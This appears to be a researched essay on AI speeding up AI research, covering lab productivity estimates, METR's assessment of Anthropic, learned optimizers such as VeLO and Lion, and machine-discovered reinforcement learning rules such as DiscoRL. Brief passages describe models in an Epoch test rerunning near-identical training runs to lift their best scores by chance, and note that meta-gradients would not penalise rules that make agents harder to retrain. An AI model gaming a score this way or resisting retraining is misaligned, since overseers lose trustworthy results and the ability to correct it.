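Ten times the labour with the same computing power makes progress about 3.5 times faster, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times faster. These figures rest on assumed exponents, but in any model where the two inputs depend on each other, increasing labour alone speeds up progress less than increasing both.

An episode in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that experiments at the company compete for computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

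### What the laboratories say about their own speed

OpenAI's account gives several indicators of faster research but does not estimate the overall speed-up. By mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. This measures how long agents run, which can be very different from how much they achieve. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This is the closest of its measures to the number of trials in the breeder's equation, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew considerably over the period.

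OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

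Anthropic gives three multiples that look like rival answers to one question but measure quite different things.

- **Eight times as much code.** In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- **Four times as much output.** In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
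- **A 52-fold speed-up on one test.** Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3× in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how slow the starting code was and says nothing direct about real training runs.

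The gain is by far the largest in the last of these, a small research loop with a fixed metric. The rest of the work limits the overall speedup, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic already has a bottleneck like this because its agents write code faster than people can review it.

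Self-reports are also somewhat suspect. A post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compares the Anthropic survey with a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as productive. METR believed this result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The true productivity gain could be anywhere in the wide range between the survey's figure and the study's.

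### An outside estimate of one laboratory

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They tracked an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

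Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

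Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than twofold was plausible.

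METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, without measuring anything separately at Anthropic. Their figure matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive of their models, so the result surprised people who already expected fast progress. The 1.7 figure carries all the uncertainty of both METR's estimate and the 80% guess.

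Doubling the pace of overall progress would require far more than twice as much work from researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, attributes progress to better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If these matter about equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra suggests the present figure may be nearer ten.

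Tadepalli objects to the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them, and counting that increase brings AI's direct share of the acceleration below half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not account for the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point concerns the computing power used to run research experiments.

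The argument over credit matters for forecasts and regulation, but less for the strength of selection, because extra experiments mean more trials to choose from regardless of who or what made them worth running. But METR's doubling is an estimate of R, the left side of the breeder's equation, and it could come from shorter generations, more trials, more accurate tests or better proposals. The public figures don't separate these causes. OpenAI's count of experiments suggests more trials, and Anthropic's speed test suggests much faster work on fixed metrics, but neither company has published how many recipe changes it tries for each one it keeps.

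Running more trials does not necessarily make selection more effective. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. When they got stuck, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which raised their best scores by chance. These reruns added trials that barely differed in true merit, so the differences selection could act on were mostly noise.

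## Optimizers learned by machine

Long before language models could edit training code, researchers had automated the search for one part of the recipe, the optimizer. Plain gradient descent changes each weight by −η · g, where g is the slope for that weight and the learning rate η is the same for all of them. If the slope is 1 for one weight and 0.001 for another, the first moves a thousand times as far, whether or not it has further to go. Adam, for years the standard choice, corrects for this with two running averages per weight, one of the slope and one of its square:

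m_new = 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

v_new = 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g²

w_new = w − η · m_new / √v_new

The full version also corrects for both averages starting at zero. A weight with a steady slope moves by about η per step however steep the slope is, because m and √v are then the same size. If the slope keeps flipping between 1 and −1, m stays near zero while √v stays near 1, and the weight moves only about a twentieth as far. A common variant, AdamW, also shrinks every weight a little at each step (weight decay).

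People arrived at these formulas through some theory and a lot of trial and error, so a machine might well find a better one.

### Replacing the formula with a network

A learned optimizer has a small neural network in place of the formula. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe the design behind much recent work. For each weight of the model in training, the network receives 39 numbers. They include the weight itself, its slope, running averages of the slope over short, medium and long stretches, averages of squared slopes across the weight's row and column in its layer, and how far training has progressed. The network has two hidden layers of four units each and fewer than 200 adjustable numbers in all. Its two outputs, a direction d and a size s, set the change:

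w_new = w − 0.001 · d · e^(0.001 · s)

The same small network updates each weight separately, so an optimizer trained on a model with a few thousand weights can also run on one with a billion.

Somebody still has to find good values for the network's own numbers, φ. This is meta-learning, which means training a learning procedure by how well the models it trains perform. The outer objective is usually the average training loss over a run of T steps, averaged again over a set of tasks:

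J(φ) = average over tasks of [L(w_1) + L(w_2) + … + L(w_T)] / T

In principle, calculus gives the slope of J for each number in φ. In practice, the calculation has to pass back through every step of the training run, and over thousands of steps the result tends to explode or vanish. Most groups therefore use evolution strategies. They draw a small random change ε, train one model with the optimizer φ + ε and another with φ − ε, and compare the losses. With n such pairs, σ for the typical size of the changes and α for the outer learning rate, the update is

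φ_new = φ − α · (1 / 2σ²n) · Σ ε · [J(φ + ε) − J(φ − ε)]

Suppose the first version reaches an average loss of 2.1 and the second 2.3. The bracket is −0.2, so φ moves in the direction of ε. It would move twice as far if the gap were 0.4. Each ε also contains changes that had nothing to do with the result, but these tend to cancel out over many pairs.

The proposals are pure blind variation, since ε is random noise. But the outer loop uses the results more fully than a keep-or-drop rule does, because a version that does badly moves φ away from it, without anyone having to record why it failed.

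Training a model to completion for every comparison takes a lot of compute. A method called persistent evolution strategies uses less by updating φ after every 50 steps or so and then continuing the same training run. It keeps a running total of the random changes made so far, so that each update also accounts for the later effects of early changes.

### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) tried to improve learned optimizers through scale, which had already improved language models. In *VeLO*, they trained a learned optimizer on a huge variety of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). A larger network used statistics about each layer to generate the tiny networks that updated that layer's weights. VeLO needed no tuning, and the user only had to specify the number of training steps.

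VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks. It was more than four times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of another Adam variant. However, the tasks were small and similar to the ones VeLO was trained on.

Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters (weights) and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. With VeLO, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained unstably and did worse than with an untuned standard optimizer. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

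On a language model with 100 million parameters, many VeLO runs diverged because the signals inside the model grew without limit until the computer's arithmetic lost precision. Metz and colleagues suspect that the cause was the model's size, which was far beyond that of VeLO's own training tasks. If the growth did no harm on those smaller tasks, the outer loop would not have selected against it. Adding weight decay stabilized the runs but introduced a setting that someone has to tune.

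Because the team scored VeLO on the final loss, not the average, the loss could stall or even rise in the middle of a run before dropping sharply near the end. This is awkward only for users who want to stop early or continue training afterwards. VeLO was never trained to continue a finished run, and it did so badly.

A year later, in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings on four larger tasks from the benchmark group MLCommons. They found that the number of steps given to VeLO itself needed tuning. VeLO reached the target training loss in time on one task only if they understated the run length by a quarter, and on another only if they gave the full length.

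VeLO was also slow at reducing training loss, the ability its outer loop had selected for. On a speed score where 1 means fastest on every task, Adam got 1.00 and VeLO 0.19 for reducing training loss within a time limit. For performance on data outside the training set, VeLO got 0.71 and Adam 0.24. Rezk and colleagues suggest that an optimizer does better on several of the tasks if it doesn't fit the training data too closely, so VeLO may have benefited from being worse at reducing training loss.

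Four tasks is a small sample, and the results depend heavily on the details of the comparison. In the original tests on MLCommons tasks, VeLO lost to tuned Adam only on a molecular-graph task, but in the re-evaluation that was the only task on which VeLO reached the lowest training loss. Still, a general-purpose optimizer justifies 4,000 TPU-months of compute only if it reliably saves time on new problems, and the re-evaluation makes that hard to believe.

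### Smaller budgets and a smaller role for the network

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) instead used only 24 GPU-hours to train their optimizer, Celo. It learned from four tasks, in which a network with one small hidden layer classifies images of 8 × 8 pixels. To get more variety from these tasks, they rescaled the network's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000 each time, which leaves the network's initial output the same but changes how it responds to training. They also split the optimizer into two parts. The first learned the update rule, and the second then learned the schedule of step sizes with that rule frozen.

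Celo was tested on 17 tasks it had not been trained on, including small language models. The main score divides tuned Adam's final loss by the learned optimizer's and averages the middle half of the results, so anything above 1 beats Adam. Celo scored 1.20. When its two parts were trained together, it scored 0.89 because the optimizer quickly overfitted the four training tasks. VeLO's design, trained on the same 24-hour budget, scored 0.96. The released VeLO, trained for 4,000 TPU-months, scored highest at 1.41, although these tasks resembled the ones it was trained on.

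Celo also reached Adam's final loss in 1.86 times fewer steps, but each step took longer. On one small vision model, a step took 39 milliseconds with Celo and 7 with Adam, so Celo would need nearly six times fewer steps to match Adam's training time. This overhead shrinks for larger models and batches, but Celo was unstable on the larger MLCommons tasks. The only part of Celo that could be used to train those models was its schedule, combined with Adam's formula, and this combination still performed worse than the best tuned optimizers.

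Celo2 therefore leaves the schedule to the user. The network now gives only a direction for each weight, and fixed formulas rescale the result. One of these comes from Muon, a human-designed optimizer from 2024. This formula adjusts the update for a whole layer at once so that a few directions don't dominate it. AdamW handles the biases and some other parameters.

Meta-training Celo2 on the same four image tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to a lower loss than VeLO and well-tuned AdamW did. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this model was a million times larger than anything in Celo2's meta-training. Celo2 also performed well over 50,000 steps on a large image task, 25 times longer than any run in its meta-training, and matched AdamW on Atari games where VeLO stalled.

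This is by far the best transfer in this line of work, but the learned network accounts for only part of it. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the best Celo2 variant reached a loss of 3.35588 and Muon 3.35636. The two optimizers differed only in the input to their fixed formula, which was a running average of the slopes in Muon and the learned network's output in Celo2. Meta-training improved the loss by only 0.0005 in that test, which could easily be noise.

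The transfer from images to language is also less clean than it looks, because people used language results in a further search beyond the automated one. The network itself learned only from tiny images, but Moudgil and colleagues compared network sizes, averaging constants and forms of rescaling by their results on a 30-million-parameter language model, a metric much closer to the final test.

Transfer improved from VeLO to Celo2 as the network controlled less. VeLO's network set everything from step sizes to the behaviour of each layer, while Celo2's network outputs only a direction and human-designed formulas determine the rest.

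### A formula found by program search

An outer loop can also search for an optimizer in the form of a short program. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that started from 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a few lines of code. At each step, the search drew two programs at random, copied the better one and mutated the copy by inserting, deleting or altering a line. The mutated copy then replaced the oldest program in the population. The whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of what VeLO's meta-training used. Starting from AdamW mattered, because the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

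The winning program contained several steps that did nothing useful, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. The team removed them and was left with Lion:

u = sign(0.9 · m + 0.1 · g)

w_new = w − η · (u + λ · w)

m_new = 0.99 · m + 0.01 · g

Lion's sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, so each step moves every weight by exactly the learning rate η, apart from the weight decay λ. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

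Readers can check such a formula and dispute it. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers*, a 2025 survey, reports that the sign function can stop some models from settling, and that a later version replaces it with a smoother arctangent. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates. Its averages discount old slopes faster than Adam's do, and the paper suggests that this may merely suit the 500-step runs used in the search. Nobody could spot a property like that by reading the numbers inside VeLO. Metz and colleagues call learned optimizers "even more inscrutable than hand-designed optimizers" and had to study theirs by observing its behavior. They found, for example, that its step sizes for different layers of one model could differ by a factor of a million.

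A readable program can still overfit its tests. In the Lion search, scores on the small tasks kept rising while performance on tasks about 500 times larger began to fall. This happened early in half of 50 runs. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore passed promising programs through a series of larger tests, each about ten times the size of the last, and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline.

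VeLO and Celo learned from training loss, while the Lion search scored programs on data outside the training set. One image model made more errors on the training data when trained with Lion than with AdamW, but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new images. A search that looked only at training loss would have ranked Lion below AdamW on that model. In other image tests, Lion cut the computing needed by up to a factor of five, but language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with the standard optimizer.

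### Where these optimizers stand in 2026

Google has used Lion in its production system for predicting clicks on search advertisements. Learned networks are less widely used, and Moudgil and colleagues describe their "limited practical adoption".

The latest attempt to change this is *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, by Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026). Their method spends more of the meta-training on the late stages of a run, where learned optimizers tend to fail, and trains the network to imitate a hand-designed optimizer before training it to do better. With less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training, the resulting version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon beat it at 1.3 billion.

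Huang and colleagues write that hand-designed optimizers "remain the dominant choice in practice". In 2022, the VeLO team expected learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed part of machine learning, and researchers have since applied outer loops to other parts, including the rules of reinforcement learning. Among optimizers, however, a formula that people wrote in 2024 still performs best at the largest scale in these tests.

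## Reinforcement learning rules discovered by machine

An optimizer lowers a loss, but somebody first has to define that loss. This is easy when a language model is learning to predict text, because the right answer is the next word. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program playing a video game, has no right answers to copy. It tries actions and occasionally receives a reward, often long after the action that earned it. The update rule turns this experience into targets, and training moves the agent's outputs towards them.

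Most human-designed rules work with two outputs, a policy that gives a probability for each available action and a value function that predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose an agent in a maze expects 5 points from where it stands. It takes a step, collects 1 point and now expects 7 more. If reward counts 1% less for each step of delay, a standard rule sets the target for the earlier prediction at 1 + 0.99 × 7 = 7.93 and moves the prediction from 5 towards it. Because the step went 2.93 points better than expected, the rule also makes the same action more likely next time. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one, which researchers call bootstrapping, lets the agent learn before it finishes the maze.

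### Two early attempts

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether an outer loop could come up with something like the value function by itself. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient, is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes sequences. It works backwards through the agent's recent steps. For each one it receives the reward, the probability of the chosen action, whether the episode ended, and a list of 30 numbers that the agent produces alongside its policy. Nobody specified what the 30 numbers should mean. The rule returns π̂, which sets how much more or less likely the action should become, and ŷ, a target for the 30 numbers. The agent's weights θ then move in the direction

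Δθ ∝ E[ π̂ · ∇ log π(a|s) − c · ∇ D(y(s), ŷ) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, y(s) is the list of 30 numbers, D is the distance between two probability distributions, and c is the weight of the second part. The search is hard because y has no effect on behaviour until the search also finds a rule that uses it.

Oh and colleagues trained the rule on toy problems, mostly small grid worlds with objects to collect. It beat a standard human-designed algorithm on most of them. A version that was given a ready-made value function did much worse than the one that learned what to predict. The learned predictions encoded something close to a value function, and the rule bootstrapped from them. The rule also worked on Atari games, which look nothing like grid worlds. However, people had to choose the learning rate and one other setting for new environments.

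Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched a much smaller space. They started from PPO, one of the most popular human-designed rules, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO belongs to a family of rules that maximize

(how much better the actions did than expected) − (a penalty for changing the policy)

An update rule provably never makes the policy worse if its penalty is never negative, and is zero and flat where the policy hasn't changed. The proof assumes that each update finds the exact maximum, but in practice updates only approximate it. Lu and colleagues replaced the penalty with a small network that began close to PPO's version, and improved it with evolution strategies, the random-nudge method used for learned optimizers. They trained it on a single task, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The resulting rule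 beat PPO on tasks it had not been trained on. When the search started from scratch, it rediscovered part of PPO's limit but produced a much weaker rule.

Lu and colleagues then used the network to derive an ordinary formula, which also beat PPO. The network's inputs all came from two quantities, the change in an action's probability and how much better than expected the action did, so a heat map can show the whole penalty. The formula includes the features that seemed to matter, such as a certain optimism about actions that had done badly in the past.

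### How DiscoRL learns its rule

At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) returned to the wider search with much harder environments and far more computing power. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, describes their system, DiscoRL.

A DiscoRL agent has five outputs. Three have a meaning that people fixed in advance: the policy π, a value q for each action, and an auxiliary prediction p about the policy. The other two, y and z, are lists of numbers with no preset meaning. The first depends only on the situation and the second also on the action. A meta-network, again an LSTM that runs backwards, takes in a stretch of the agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings and produces the targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an independent summary, gives the agent's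 loss in simplified form:

L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

The auxiliary loss, L_aux, covers q and p. If the agent is evenly split between left and right and the target is 70 to 30 in favor of left, a step of gradient descent makes left slightly more likely. At the start, the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets are too, and agents learn nothing useful from them.

The outer loop improves those weights, η. (The same letter often stands for the learning rate, which is α below.) Its objective, J(η), is the average reward collected by agents that train with the rule, across many environments. The slope of J comes from the chain rule:

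∇J(η) ≈ E[ (∇_η θ) · (∇_θ J) ]

The meta-gradient is the product of two factors. The first is how the agent's weights would have differed if the rule had been slightly different while the agent was learning. The second is how the agent's reward would change if its weights were slightly different.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the agent have one weight θ, let the rule consist of one number η that serves as the target for θ, and let every update close a tenth of the gap between them. Raising η by 1 then raises θ by 0.1 after one update, by 0.19 after two and by about 0.65 after ten. If each unit of θ is worth 2 points of reward, the meta-gradient after two updates is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, and the outer loop raises η. With plain gradient descent as the inner loop, the general form is

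dθ_new/dη = (1 − α · ∂²L/∂θ²) · dθ/dη − α · ∂²L/∂η∂θ

The first term carries forward the rule's influence through earlier updates, and the second adds its direct influence on the latest update. In the toy case, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19.

A real agent has too many weights for anyone to write these derivatives out, so software computes the product by working backwards through the updates. The ordinary method stores intermediate results from each update, so its memory use grows with the number of updates. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that cut memory use by up to 95% in a representative case. The calculation contains one gradient nested inside another, and the method runs part of it forwards instead of backwards, which avoids storing many of the intermediate results. DiscoRL uses this technique.

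DiscoRL backpropagates through only a limited window of updates rather than the agent's whole lifetime, which biases the search toward short-term gains. If a change to the rule helps immediately but makes the agent harder to train a million steps later, the meta-gradient includes the benefit but not the harm.

### Results on games

The first rule, Disco57, came from training agents on 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it scored 13.86 on the same games, higher than agents trained with any earlier published rule. The conventional scale sets random play at 0 and a human tester at 1. The figure averages the middle half of the results, so a few very high scores cannot inflate it. Because the rule was discovered on these same games, 13.86 is a poor guide to how well it works elsewhere.

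Results on benchmarks not used for discovery are better evidence. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, without tricks specific to NetHack. For the second rule, Disco103, Oh and colleagues added ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks to the discovery environments, bringing the total to 103. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in their main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter, a survival game it had not trained on, and came close to MuZero, DeepMind's system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, on the puzzle game Sokoban.

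More varied environments therefore seem to produce better rules. The *Paper Notes* conclude that toy environments are not enough to discover rules for hard problems. Learned Policy Gradient fits this conclusion because it was discovered in toy environments and reached only what Oh and colleagues called "non-trivial performance" on Atari.

The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or only three full training runs on each. A person testing update rules by hand could try three of them in the same number of steps. The search still took a lot of computing power. Finding Disco57 took 1,024 cores of Google's AI chips for 64 hours, and finding Disco103 took 2,048 cores for 60 hours.

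### A population without competition

DiscoRL trains a population of agents, 128 for Disco57 and 206 for Disco103, and replaces each agent after a while. This resembles evolution, but the agents do not compete. They all learn by the same rule, and every replacement starts from scratch, so a successful agent leaves no more descendants than an unsuccessful one. DiscoRL computes a gradient from each agent and uses the average to update the rule.

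In the Price equation, this is a population of one rule. The covariance term, which measures selection, is therefore zero, and all the improvement comes through δ, the difference between a rule and its successor. The outer loop calculates that difference instead of leaving it to chance. A keep-or-drop search uses a full training run to find out only whether the score went up, while the meta-gradient gives a direction for every weight in the rule after each window of updates. That is probably much of the reason three lifetimes per game could be enough.

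*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which evolution strategies often found better rules than meta-gradients did. Evolution strategies can score a complete training run, so they avoid the bias that comes from using only a short window of it.

A meta-gradient estimates only how a small change in the rule would affect reward in environments already in the set. If the same change also made the trained agents more reckless, or harder to retrain for another job, the meta-gradient would not reflect this unless reward changed too.

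### What the invented predictions mean

Oh and colleagues found that the predictions y and z often spike shortly before important events, such as large rewards, and carry information about how random the agent's policy will soon be. The predictions depend on parts of the screen that have little effect on the policy and the value function. Changing later predictions also changes the targets for earlier ones, so the discovered rule has its own form of bootstrapping.

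Unlike the predictions in Learned Policy Gradient, y and z do not act as a value function. One likely reason is that DiscoRL agents already have q, which leaves y and z free to represent something else. Nobody can yet fully explain what they represent or why they help. The formula that Lu and colleagues extracted had two underlying quantities, whereas Disco103 has 754,778 parameters, too many to display in a heat map, according to the count in Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a version of the rule converted for other software.

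People can still learn about such a rule by trying it, and DeepMind released Disco103 for anyone to use. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, a human-designed rule from 2015, on six tasks. DQN did better on four of them, including Breakout, where it averaged 9.2 points against 1.6 for Disco103. The test conditions were new for Disco103, because the agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers instead of images, and they trained for 4 million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million for DiscoRL's agents. Still, a user who knew only the published Atari results would hardly have expected DQN to do better at Breakout.

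Gaspard's main experiment repeated the discovery procedure with little compute (about 616 GPU-hours), using 16 artificial games whose workings and rewards came from randomly generated neural networks. Agents trained with the new rule did better than agents trained with its random starting version on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, but they did worse than DQN on those six. One discovery run is not enough to tell whether the games were too narrow or the training too short, but it confirms that the method works outside DeepMind, at least up to basic competence.

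Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in teams, which were absent from the environments used to discover it. In short navigation runs, a team with a Disco103 agent improved by 1.07 points. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the initial version of its partner, the team scored 0.12 points worse than before any training. The partner had learned to compensate for the Disco103 agent. In runs eight times as long, Disco103 overtook the standard human-designed method for teams, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

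The differences were larger in *Overcooked*, a game in which players share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by the standard method scored 18.5 with their own partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, because they followed rigid routines and kept getting in the other player's way. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. No single-player benchmark would have revealed the rule's weakness or its strength, and Luo and Li needed more than 1,800 runs to measure them.

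### Rules that language models write

A language model can write an update rule as ordinary code, which people can read. Goldie and colleagues compared this approach with several other ways of discovering the same components, which included PPO's penalty and two optimizers for reinforcement learning. One approach trained a neural network directly. Others trained a second network to imitate the first, or fitted a formula to it. In the language-model approach, OpenAI's o3-mini started from a human-designed algorithm and used the scores of its earlier proposals to suggest the next one. Goldie and colleagues rated the approaches as follows.

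| Approach | Training experience needed | Time to find the rule | Readability | Copes with complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Imitate it with a same-size network | None extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Fit a formula to it | None extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language model writes code | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

The language model's search takes little compute because it tries tens of algorithms rather than thousands. Most of the model's proposals are at least sensible, whereas random edits to a program usually break it.

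The language model's performance depended on the job. For PPO's penalty, its rules were the worst on the training tasks and the best on new ones. They had stayed close to PPO, which already works on a wide range of problems, while the trained networks had specialized. For a simple optimizer with easily understood inputs, the language model did best on both training and new tasks. It did badly on an optimizer with many unusual inputs, such as how inactive the neuron a weight feeds into has become. It couldn't use these inputs well even when each was explained, and much of its code crashed. In another version of that job it started from Adam, and the best optimizer it produced was nearly identical to Adam. Goldie and colleagues could not use the language model for Learned Policy Gradient because there was no human-designed algorithm of that form to start from.

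These results come from one search per method, and o3-mini is an old model. The language model's optimizers also benefited from a learning rate tuned for each environment. Even so, it makes sense that a language model does well where the literature has many good examples and poorly where a rule has to combine many signals that nobody has combined before.

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, used newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and tried to force originality by banning the standard ingredients, including value bootstrapping. This search does resemble natural selection. Several populations of rules evolve separately. The language model either rewrites one component of a parent rule or merges two parents, preferably ones whose code differs. The new rule replaces the weakest member of its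 population only if it scores at least the population's average.

Each candidate needed 25 training runs, five on each of five small control tasks. A generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so ten generations used roughly 1,200 GPU-hours. That is far less compute than DiscoRL used, but the tasks are also very small, and nobody has compared the two kinds of rule directly.

GPT-5.2 produced the two best rules. Both learn a model of the environment, use it to plan a few steps ahead and train the policy on the plans. On Swimmer, a task outside the search, they scored 248 and 220, compared with 95 for the best human-designed rule. On Walker2d, also outside the search, they scored 1,604 and 1,298, compared with 4,595 for the best human-designed rule. Sygkounas and colleagues describe them as new combinations of known mechanisms, not new kinds of update, despite the ban.

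The metric also shaped which rules won. The search scored each rule by the highest reward its agents reached at any point in training, even if they lost it afterwards, and the winning rules often reach a good policy and then fail to keep it. Sygkounas and colleagues later added a learned value estimate to one of these rules. Results became more consistent from run to run, but the peaks were lower on every task they tried, so a search that counted only peaks would have rejected the steadier version.

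## Searching over reward functions

DiscoRL searched for a better way to learn from rewards that people had already chosen. An outer loop can also search over the reward function itself. There are then two measures of success: the reward each agent trains on, and a fitness function that ranks the reward functions by how well their agents turn out. In the research loop, the metric serves as the fitness function.

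The fitness function might seem the obvious thing to use as the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that another reward often works better, even when fitness is all that matters. They defined the optimal reward for a given learner as

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h(r))]

Here h(r) is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward r, F is the fitness of that life, and E averages over the environments the agent might face. The candidate rewards include fitness itself, so r* never does worse on average than using fitness as the reward.

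### The thirsty agent and the hungry bird

One of their agents moves around a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and hunger returns one step after each meal. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The agent has 75,000 steps to learn.

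Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which differed in the numbers they gave to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward per step is 0.04 lower when the agent is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, but when the penalty was too large, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

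In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues described a more extreme case. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one, and whenever the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird sees a worm only when standing on it. It also plans badly, because it assumes that what it sees now is all it needs to know, and so it keeps expecting food where it found some before. The search could combine two rewards:

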